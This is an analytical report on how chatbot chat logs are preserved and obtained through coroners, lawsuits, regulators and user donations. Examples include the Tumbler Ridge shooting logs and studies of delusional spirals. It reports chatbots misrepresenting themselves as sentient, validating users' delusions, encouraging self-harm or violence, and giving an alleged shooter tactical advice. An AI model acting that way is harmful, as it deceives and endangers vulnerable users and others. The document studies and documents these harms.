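In the United Kingdom, a coroner investigating a child's death can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to send an online service a data preservation notice, which forbids the service from altering or deleting the child's data. Since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has had to issue one whenever a coroner supplies the required details, according to its *Statement* (2025) on these notices. Some platforms automatically delete data from inactive accounts, as Ofcom (2025) warned when it proposed its guidance, so an early notice is more likely to preserve data.

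The coroner has to know which services to name. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Appendix 1 Template letter to Ofcom* (2025) has spaces for each service and for the child's email addresses, mobile number and usernames. If nobody has noticed that the child used a chatbot, the coroner won't list it.

Coroners were also slow to use the power. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), one peer complained that coroners were not routinely asking for notices. Requests for the data itself, which come later, are rare too. According to Ofcom's *Section 101 requests and section 163 of the Online Safety Act*, four services responded to such requests in 2024, two in 2025 and seven in 2026 by the time of its reply in July.

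Parliament has since tried to make the process automatic. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* describes a change in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that followed a campaign by Ellen Roome in memory of her son Jools. Senior coroners will have to notify Ofcom when a child aged 5 to 17 dies in their area, unless an exception applies. One peer told the Lords in March that the aim was for services to preserve the child's data within five days. The same peer objected that the government's draft let coroners withhold a notice if they decided it would serve no purpose, whereas the agreed exceptions covered deaths such as road accidents and illness in hospital. The Act became law at the end of April, but the duty to notify did not start immediately, so coroners need to check whether it is in force.

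It is unclear whether these notices apply to chatbots. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance No 46 Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (2025) limits them to services that Ofcom regulates under the Online Safety Act, which are mainly search engines and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot may qualify if it searches the web or lets users share its replies, but may not if it only holds private conversations.

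Baroness Kidron referred to "differences of opinion between Parliament and the regulator" about the Act's scope, in remarks collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood expects stricter rules for chatbot companies in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, but ministers were still considering further legislation when it was written. For now, a coroner could name the chatbot in the letter to Ofcom and write directly to the company. Neither version of the scheme helps when an adult has died.

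### A deletion discovered on day 45

Suppose a ChatGPT user deletes several conversations on day 0 and dies on day 2. OpenAI permanently deletes the conversations on day 30. On day 45, a friend tells the family that the user had been confiding in ChatGPT. The table shows what each tool would have saved. Where police or a coroner got involved early, it assumes they did so on day 10.

| Tool | When it starts | Deleted chats on day 45 |
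|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty to preserve | When OpenAI can foresee a lawsuit, probably not before day 45 | Gone, and probably no penalty |
| Lawyer's letter about the account | Day 45 | Gone, but the letter protects undeleted chats and surviving account and safety records |
| US police request | Day 10, if officers notice the app and the Act applies | Saved until day 100, or day 190 if police renew the request |
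| UK coroner's notice | Day 10, if the user was a child and Ofcom regulates the service | Saved for at least six months |
| Order covering all users | Before day 0 | Saved until the court or the parties end the hold |

The letter fails only because the family learned of the chats too late. If the friend had spoken up on day 20, a letter sent that day could have saved all of them. Even then, the family would have had little time, because OpenAI promises to delete chats *within* 30 days and may do so sooner.

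The result would be different for other chatbots. A police request on day 10 would come too late to preserve a temporary Gemini chat, but Anthropic might still have a deleted Claude conversation on day 45 if its systems had flagged it.

The easiest improvement would be for police and coroners to ask about chatbot use in the first days after an unexplained death or suicide, before anyone knows whether the conversations matter. They could ask the company to preserve the records for that one account, then let the request lapse if the conversations turned out to be irrelevant.

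### The cost of keeping everyone's chats

Only the order covering all users saves the deleted chats in the example if nobody acts in the first 30 days. But it also keeps the deleted chats of an enormous number of people who had no part in the lawsuit. Many of them will have deleted a conversation because they regretted writing it.

OpenAI warned that keeping deleted chats increases the risk of data breaches, The Decoder reported. The company has an interest in making that argument, but it is correct that erased chats can't be stolen. Police and lawyers in unrelated cases could also demand the stored chats. OpenAI limits their use to "meeting legal obligations", which could include complying with a warrant in another case.

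A broad hold on deletion is hard to justify for a single incident, because a hold on one account would preserve the relevant chats if it came in time. It is easier to justify when researchers want to know how common a harm is, because deletion could bias their sample. Even then, they don't need every deleted chat. A court or regulator could have the company keep a small random sample of chats awaiting deletion, remove identifying details and compare them with the chats that users kept. If the two groups were similar, there would be little reason to hold more.

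A narrower order might also have been possible in the copyright case. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to keep only the chats that referred to the publishers' articles. The publishers say it could already search for such material. If they are right, OpenAI could have spared most of its users the blanket order, which it later condemned as an attack on their privacy.

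Companies could instead delay deletion only for conversations that their safety systems have flagged, as Anthropic does. This would preserve evidence of the most serious incidents even if nobody noticed them before the usual deletion date. But most people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts presumably don't die or sue, and the company would be keeping their most painful conversations after they had asked it to erase them. A fixed hold of a few months would be long enough for the family in the example and would intrude on those users' privacy much less than Anthropic's two-year limit.

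None of these tools lets a researcher read the records. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the chats it still holds from 2025, and that it will not turn them over to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". Even investigators who have the data may leave it unread for years. Police downloaded Jools's data in 2022 but were only beginning to examine it in January 2026, according to the peer who raised the case that month.

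## Obtaining logs through courts and regulators

An outsider can read chat logs against the company's wishes only through a lawsuit, a regulator's powers or a law that gives researchers access. Most people who obtain logs this way are lawyers, the experts they hire, and officials. An academic who isn't involved in a case has to wait for a court to make the records public, or apply under a scheme like the European Union's.

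| Route | Who reads the logs | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of evidence in a lawsuit | The parties' lawyers and the experts they retain | Usually only what reaches the public court file |
| Demand from a US state attorney general | State investigators and any experts they hire | What the state puts in a complaint or report |
| Unsealing of court records | Anyone | Anything in the unsealed records |
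| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | Their results, but not the logs |

### How a lawsuit opens the logs

In a US lawsuit, each side can use discovery to demand evidence that is relevant to the dispute and proportionate to what is at stake. A family suing a chatbot company can ask for the user's chat log and for records the user never had, such as safety scores and staff notes about the account. If the company refuses, the family's lawyers can ask the judge to order the company to hand them over.

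A researcher can take part as the family's retained expert. This is probably the deepest access an outsider can get, because the expert can work with the original log and match it to medical records. But one side pays the expert, and the protective order normally forbids using the evidence outside the case. An expert who testifies must also disclose the facts and data behind the opinion, which lets the company's experts check the work.

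The company may also ask for the investigators' own test conversations. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) describes how OpenAI sought the ChatGPT logs of authors who were suing it for copyright infringement. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over everything, but the district judge protected prompts that their lawyers had written, except those the complaint relied on. A family's lawyers should therefore expect to hand over any replayed conversation they quote in the complaint.

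People outside the case can ask a judge to unseal records. A technology law clinic at New York University did this in a Georgia suit against OpenAI, and neither side opposed it. The court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) found that no one had shown that harm to anyone's privacy "clearly outweighs the public interest". A university group can therefore get sealed records without working for either side, though a request for someone's intimate conversations would probably meet more resistance.

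### Twenty million conversations in the copyright case

The largest known transfer of chat logs to outsiders came from the copyright suits that also produced the May 2025 preservation order. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs in July 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million, using its own software to remove identifying details. The publishers accepted but kept the right to ask for more.

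In October, OpenAI changed its offer. It proposed to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It also offered general data on how people had used ChatGPT in the sample, PPC Land reported. The publishers wanted the whole sample, and on 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it.

Wang reasoned that conversations with no copied articles could still matter. OpenAI's defence was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and ordinary conversations could help to show what people used ChatGPT for. She called users' privacy interests sincere but found three safeguards sufficient:

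- The sample was tiny compared with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held.
- OpenAI would de-identify the conversations.
- A protective order limited access to the publishers' lawyers and the experts working for them.

OpenAI (2025) told the court that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with the proportionality requirement. In an earlier filing quoted in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, the company said its users were not involved in the case and had no chance to object. It also accused the publishers of hypocrisy for withholding their own staff's chat logs on the ground that these might contain sensitive information.

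District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He found no legal authority requiring her to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company (quoted by the law firm Jones Walker).

That answers the comparison with wiretaps better than the privacy objection. Users sent their messages to OpenAI, not to a newspaper's lawyers, and some wrote about relatives and colleagues who hadn't sent OpenAI those messages themselves. Stein was also reviewing another judge's rulings, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". So another judge could weigh the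 same interests differently without contradicting him.

The first safeguard weakened in March 2026, when the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs. Schliep (2026) reported in *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL* that the ruling also covered an executive's personal journal. Together, the two orders cover 108 million logs, or 90% of what the publishers had first requested.

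### What carries over to a case of personal harm

De-identification does little harm to the evidence in a copyright case, since a copied article is still recognisable without the user's name. But a family investigating a death needs one person's log with its dates and details intact. The privacy concerns also differ, because the family's request affects one user and the people that user mentioned, rather than the users in 20 million conversations.

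Wang's reasoning about relevance could help families more than the orders themselves. If a company argues that its chatbot normally directs suicidal users to help, conversations in which it did so and conversations in which it didn't are both relevant. On that basis, a family could request a sample of other users' logs to measure how often the safeguards fail. The company might answer that conversations about suicide are far more sensitive than a sample of everything people ask ChatGPT, and a judge could reasonably demand stronger protection for them.

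The choice between a full sample and search results matters just as much when investigating harm to users. National Law Review points out that when one side controls the search, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete. Someone looking for copied articles can at least search for the exact text, but people express despair in many different ways. A keyword search by the company would miss many of them without anyone outside knowing.

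A sample like the one in the copyright case would still be poorly suited to studying harms that develop over months. If OpenAI holds at least 20 billion logs, a random sample of 20 million contains at most one in a thousand. A user with 1,000 conversations would contribute about one of them, and the additional 88 million logs would bring that to about five. Researchers could follow people over time only if a court ordered a sample of users rather than logs, with all of each user's conversations under a single pseudonym, which would make each person easier to recognise.

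### The Tumbler Ridge logs

The first major ruling on publishing chat logs connected to an alleged harm came in the lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police about the first account and that the company's leaders refused.

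Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 people who were present at the school sued in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The province, which was investigating the deaths, filed its own suit in California that month. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general at the time, said OpenAI had refused the government's request for the chats.

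By the autumn, the argument in court was about whether the public could see the logs. A company needs stronger reasons to keep court filings secret than to keep evidence exchanged in discovery private, because the public normally has a right to see filings. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

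OpenAI's three legal arguments failed for different reasons:

- **The Stored Communications Act.** This US law restricts what providers may disclose of their users' communications. OpenAI did not show that it applies to ChatGPT.
- **Canadian privacy law.** Corley found OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's law vague. The request had been pending for more than a month, and no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest.
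- **The police investigation.** The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had not asked for the logs to stay sealed. The provincial government opposed sealing them.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds. A classmate or relative whom Van Rootselaar described to ChatGPT may not know that the log mentions them, so their silence is little evidence of whether they would object. OpenAI had made a similar point on behalf of its users in New York. A judge could address this by having someone remove third parties' details from a log before its release.

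Corley allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested, including of "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making weapons or explosives. She refused to remove "potential minor sexual content". Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, and the chatbot's alleged answers to her requests for violent sexualised fantasies were central to the case. Removing those answers would have hidden the conduct the public most needed to assess.

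The judge set the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs for 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. The parties have 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for keeping those conversations sealed. The first release may not include the complete logs. According to Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, the plaintiffs will file amended complaints that quote the chats at length, but the parties still have to settle the redactions to the full logs. Because the plaintiffs will choose the quotations, researchers should wait for the full logs before judging how ChatGPT usually responded to the shooter.

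OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada. It argues that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, out of reach of a California court's subpoenas, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in choosing its court, but the difficulty is real. An investigation of what ChatGPT contributed needs the chat logs and evidence of staff decisions from California, as well as evidence from the police, doctors and teachers in Canada who knew Van Rootselaar.

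### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies, so OpenAI or another company could still make a better case. The Colorado Lawyer article, published several months before her ruling, argues that the Act probably covers chatbots because they transmit messages, as email services do, and store them for users to return to. In an earlier case, a court treated Facebook and MySpace as covered and blocked civil subpoenas for private messages. But the article found no reported decision on conversations with a chatbot.

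There are good arguments that the Act does not bar chatbot companies from disclosing chats. A chatbot company is arguably the recipient of the user's message as well as its carrier, and a recipient can consent to disclosure. Also, the Act's rule for storage services covers only providers that lack permission to use the contents for other purposes, so it may not cover a company that trains its models on chats.

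The answer affects almost every route to a log. The table shows what would probably follow in each case.

| Situation | If the Act covers chatbots | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer subpoenas a company that nobody is suing | The company can't hand over the chats without consent | The company may have to comply if the request is relevant and reasonable |
| A family sues the company itself | The company could still argue that it needs consent | Ordinary discovery rules apply |
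| The company wants to give chats to researchers | It needs consent | The Act is no obstacle, but privacy law and its own promises may be |
| US police ask for a 90-day hold on deletion | The company must keep the records | The police need another legal basis |

If the law applies, it therefore both helps and hinders investigators, because police can stop a company from deleting a log but private parties will find it harder to read one. The order covering 20 million logs fits better with the view that the law doesn't apply, since the users in that sample never consented. Stein's reasons, as National Law Review summarises them, do not address whether it applies.

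Lawyers can often get chat logs through the user instead of the company. Colorado Lawyer cites a case in which Detroit had to produce text messages stored by its pager company, because the city could obtain them itself. In another case, a court ordered a litigant to let an email provider release his messages. By the same reasoning, a living user who can download a chat history controls it, and a court can order the user to produce it. A willing user can give the history to an investigator without a court order.

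### When the user has died

A dead user can't log in or consent, so the question is who can act for them. Usually this is the estate's personal representative, meaning the executor or administrator. Most US states have adopted versions of a uniform law on digital property, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. It treats the *content* of electronic communications differently from other digital property:

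- A company must give the representative the content of communications only if the user had agreed to this, for example in a will or an online setting, or if a court orders it.
- It must generally hand over other digital property on request, unless the user prohibited this or a court decides otherwise.

The uniform law borrows its definition of an electronic communication from federal law, so the dispute over whether chatbot conversations qualify applies here too. If a conversation with ChatGPT is a communication, a family will usually need a court order, since few people leave instructions about their chats. If it is more like a private document stored online, the representative may be entitled to it by default. A representative can avoid losing time on this question by asking for a court order from the start.

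Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The family lacks its own copy of Soelberg's chat logs, and the suit alleges that OpenAI is refusing to provide them in full, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. It also relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica that the company had no clear policy on users' data after death. With a published policy, families would at least know which documents to send and how long an answer should take.

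The victim, Adams, and the user, Soelberg, were members of the same family. Her estate has a strong reason to want the logs, but that doesn't give it the right to consent on his behalf. Soelberg's son supports the lawsuit, so the relatives' interests may largely coincide in this case. But after a school shooting, the victims' families may want everything published while the attacker's relatives want nothing published.

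In the Raine case, OpenAI relied on the dead user's full chat history in its defence. It was entitled to do so once the family had sued, but this is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to use a dead person's chats. Raine's parents had their own copy and could check what the company said about it, whereas Adams' estate would not be able to check a similar claim until discovery produced the complete log. A court could prevent this imbalance by barring a company from relying on any part of a log that it has not given to the other side.

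### What attorneys general and privacy regulators can demand

Under most US states' consumer protection laws, the attorney general can seek evidence from a company before suing by issuing a civil investigative demand. This is a kind of subpoena that requires the company to produce documents, answer written questions or give sworn testimony. The company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand. Once the state sues, as eight did on a single day in October 2026, it can also use ordinary discovery.

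An attorney general can ask for much that a single family would struggle to get, such as:

- counts of flagged conversations and of the actions staff took
- test results from before and after a model's release
- system prompts and the dates on which the company changed them
- complaints from users and their relatives

None of this requires reading a user's conversations, apart from some of the complaints. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it would again restrict the state's access to the chats themselves. The Act's text lets government agencies obtain some stored content with a subpoena and notice to the user. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large providers generally insist on one. Civil investigators can't normally get a warrant, but they can use a subpoena to get basic account details, which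 would help establish who owned an account.

Researchers hired by a state attorney general's office can see some of the evidence it collects, subject to the state's confidentiality rules. Other researchers see what the state chooses to publish. Attorneys general are trying to win cases and have no duty to publish findings that help the company, so an academic who wants a balanced account would have to ask the office for the underlying data. State public records laws often don't require the office to release material from an open investigation.

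Privacy regulators can also order companies to produce documents, but companies can contest those orders too. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI cited the province's privacy law in its objection in California. The two positions can be consistent, since a regulator can exceed its powers, but they make it harder to see the California objection as mainly a defence of privacy.

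### Vetted researchers under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving independent researchers a right of access. It covers "very large" online platforms and search engines, which are those that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules for access to their non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. An application works like this:

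1. The researcher finds out what data the service holds, partly from an overview that the company has to publish.
2. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a digital services coordinator. The application can go to the coordinator where the company has its EU base, often Ireland, or to the one in the researcher's own country, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.
3. The coordinator in the company's country checks the researcher and the project. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding and be able to keep the data secure. The project must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.
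4. If the application passes, that coordinator sends the company a reasoned request, which sets out the data and the conditions of access.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide.
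6. The researcher analyses the data under the agreed conditions, which may require a secure research environment, and publishes the results free of charge.

Under this process, unlike in private arrangements, the company doesn't choose the researchers, and it can't refuse access simply because the results may embarrass it. Systemic risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users could qualify. An inquiry into one death probably couldn't, because the law covers risks across the EU rather than fault in a particular case.

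The main obstacle is that the law may not cover the chatbot. By the end of 2025, the Commission had not designated ChatGPT or any other stand-alone chatbot. OpenAI had by then reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's *search* feature, far above the threshold, and the Commission was considering whether to designate it. Applicants should first check whether the chatbot is on the Commission's current list, and then check the scope of its designation, because one limited to search might not cover a conversation in which ChatGPT never searched the web.

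There is a stronger case that the Act already covers chatbots built into designated platforms. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, operates inside X, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into how X had deployed it. A researcher could argue that conversations with Grok on X are part of the platform's data. That argument wouldn't apply to conversations in Grok's separate app.

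Another provision of Article 40 covers data that anyone can see on a designated service, and researchers at non-profit bodies outside universities can use it too. It could cover Grok's public replies to posts on X, but not private chats. Even this limited right has been hard to enforce. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

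### What stays confidential and what gets out

When experts analyze chat logs for a court case, their work may never be read outside it. An expert with a complete log might find that the chatbot repeatedly encouraged a delusion, but be unable to warn other researchers. Lawyers may also decide not to use an expert whose findings weaken their case, so the reports that become public are a biased sample of what experts found.

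Lawsuits often settle before a trial makes the evidence public. The chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits by several families, including one over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy. Families may need the money or want to avoid a trial, and it would be unfair to expect them to continue for the sake of research. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs might have settled too, in which case there might have been no ruling on the logs. Premier David Eby blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

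Some records become public outside the courts' control. A reporter for the magazine Mother Jones obtained the chat logs of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) says the logs show ChatGPT giving him tactical advice just before the attack. The magazine later published parts of Van Rootselaar's conversations, citing unnamed sources. This reporting informed the public months before the court did, but readers could not check the text or see what the excerpts left out.

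The leaks also helped to unseal the Tumbler Ridge logs, because Corley treated earlier publicity as a reason against keeping them secret. That makes sense for the passages the press had already published, but it is a poor reason to release the rest, and it could reward people for leaking records they want a court to unseal.

If a redaction misses something, a released log may reveal a dead teenager's sexual thoughts or a mother's illness, and copies will remain online even if the court later corrects the file. The dead can't object, and EU data protection law generally doesn't protect them. Their relatives and friends may appear throughout the conversations and have interests of their own.

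A lawsuit could make a chat log useful to researchers without the full log becoming public. Federal judges can appoint their own expert, who could read the whole log and file a public report on how the chatbot behaved without reproducing most of the conversation. The parties could also agree in a settlement to give researchers a de-identified copy, if the user or the user's representative consents. Under either approach, researchers would still depend on someone else having sued.

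## Collecting logs from users and families

Users and families can donate chat logs to researchers without a lawsuit or the company's permission, and the main independent studies of chatbots and delusions rely on these donations. Researchers can use donated logs to see in detail what a chatbot wrote to people who came to harm, but not to work out how often such harm happens.

### How a donation works

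Studies of ordinary use tend to recruit paid participants from crowdwork sites, where people do small online tasks. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) obtained 202,590 conversations from 1,252 such participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Researchers who study harm have to go through support groups, journalists and public appeals instead. Researchers can also get logs from a commercial data provider. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from a firm that had paid the users. The researchers never saw the users' names, which protected the donors but made it hard to ask them about a conversation.

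Researchers should get consent before donors export their chat logs, so that anyone who declines hasn't already created a file of private conversations. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), participants received the export instructions only after agreeing to a form that explained their right to withdraw and the main risk, which was that something in the conversations might breach their confidentiality. The form should also describe the research specifically. Donors to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) knew that the researchers would study what AI systems could infer about them. For a harm investigation, the form should warn donors that a court might order the researchers to hand over their copy of the logs.

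The donor then requests the file, which can take up to seven days to arrive, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. If the donor requested it in ChatGPT's settings, the download link expires after 24 hours and works only while they are signed in to the same account. Someone who can't sign in can use OpenAI's Privacy Portal, but may have to prove ownership through the account's email inbox or phone number. A family that cancels a dead relative's phone contract could therefore lose its easiest way to get the log. Users of ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Healthcare can't export their own chats and have to ask whoever manages the workspace.

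Some tools remove identifying details before the file leaves the donor's computer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a script that ran in the browser and stripped out names and email addresses. A later study of the same donations, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), describes automated de-identification on arrival, so the files may have been de-identified twice. The tool in *Value Faces* (2026), which collects chats from messaging apps, shows donors a preview and sends nothing until they confirm. After an incident, the family should also keep the unaltered export, because investigators will need it to authenticate the log.

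Next, the researchers screen the logs. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, because they wanted to follow changes over time. Researchers then usually run more de-identification software and store the result on a restricted server. Karnam and colleagues promise to delete their data within three years of finishing the project.

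Researchers who store logs under restricted access may still send the text outside their team. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sent conversations to AI companies for automated classification, under terms that bar the companies from training on them. A donor who blames an AI company for a breakdown may still object, and researchers should tell them about this before they agree to donate.

Withdrawing a donated chat log becomes harder once researchers publish data derived from it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella let donors withdraw, but they also published a set of labels for every conversation, along with the donor's age, gender and country. Researchers can delete their own copy of a log but can't recall labels that other people have downloaded. A consent form should give the date after which donors can no longer withdraw completely. The *Value Faces* team discards all message text after labelling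 it, which leaves little to withdraw but also stops anyone from checking the labels.

### What the export leaves out

An official export contains much more than a chat pasted into a document, but less than the company holds. Karnam and colleagues say it contains the user's profile, conversations, shared chats, ratings of replies, and files that the user uploaded or ChatGPT generated. They didn't collect the profile. Their list doesn't mention safety scores, staff notes or stored memory.

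| Record | Official ChatGPT export | PDF or Word copy | OpenAI's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message times and model name | Yes | Usually missing | Yes, and it should also show the exact version |
| Replies the user rejected, and earlier versions of edited prompts | Yes, as side branches | Usually missing | Yes |
| Hidden system and tool messages | Some | No | Yes |
| Safety scores and staff notes | Not among the listed files | No | Yes, while retained |
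| Deleted chats | No | Only if the user copied them first | Until OpenAI purges them |

ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, which gains a branch whenever the user edits a prompt or asks for another reply. Researchers usually want a single thread, so they keep the branch marked as current and drop the others, along with the hidden messages. That is reasonable for a study of averages, but when investigating an incident, the discarded branches could show that ChatGPT refused a dangerous request four times before complying.

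### The logs of nineteen people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of donated logs from people who reported psychological harm. Some of the 19 participants answered an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support group, which had identifiers removed from their logs before the researchers saw them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

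After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted the message, from 0 to 10. The team counted most codes as present at a score of 7 or higher, and those about self-harm and violence at 9 or higher.

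To check the model, human raters judged 560 messages without seeing its answers. Its answers matched the raters' majority judgment 77.9% of the time. The model had already flagged half of these messages. The other half were chosen at random, so they better show how it performed on the logs as a whole. In the random half, the model flagged 49 messages and the raters flagged 25, with 19 flagged by both. The model therefore seems to overcount, and many of the study's percentages may be too high.

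For the two most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. Their review removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages the model had missed.

The main findings were:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.
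- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages.
- Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.
- When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.
- When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper says in one place that they encouraged it in a third of cases and in another that they did so in 17%.

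Three participants account for 57% of all the messages, so percentages calculated across all messages mostly reflect those three. The researchers also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 users appeared delusional.

The study is good evidence that widely used chatbots encouraged delusions, and sometimes self-harm, in real conversations. A handful of authentic logs is enough to establish that. But researchers can't use these or other volunteered logs to determine how often such harm occurs or what caused it. Even the link between romance and conversation length is hard to interpret, since people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic. Donated logs have also been used to test newer models, in the replay experiment by Moore and colleagues described earlier.

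### Modelling how delusions build up

In April 2026, an overlapping team used the same 19 people's logs to ask who influences whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, labelled each of 390,447 messages as endorsing a delusion or not. Users endorsed one in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6%. The researchers then built a statistical model to predict each label from the earlier ones:

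log-odds of a delusional message = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂

Here *a* is the speaker's baseline, z₁ is the remaining influence of the speaker's own delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the other party's. Each new delusional message raises *z*, which then fades at a steady rate. The weights b₁ and b₂ set how strongly that influence counts. If delusional messages come quickly enough, their effects pile up. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1.09 roughly triples the odds.)

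| Influence | Weight (*b*) | Turns until half has faded | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own earlier messages contributed the most on average. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, the predictions became clearly worse.

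This is consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't prove one. The test shows that a chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, which could also happen if both were following a topic the user would have pursued anyway. An experiment would show whether the chatbot's messages influence the user's, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

The labelling may also exaggerate the short-term effects. The software labelled each message using the three before it as context, so a delusional message could have made it more likely to label the next one delusional too. The researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't account for labelling errors, although about a third of the user messages labelled delusional were mislabelled by the human raters' standard. They could check whether the context inflated the effects by relabelling a sample of messages without it and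 running the model again.

### Reports without logs

The Human Line Project also collects written accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, which the group gathered between August 2025 and February 2026 and stripped of identifiers. Chatbot users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements.

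The raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports and job loss in 16.8%. Four reports, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. Thirteen reports concerned people under 18.

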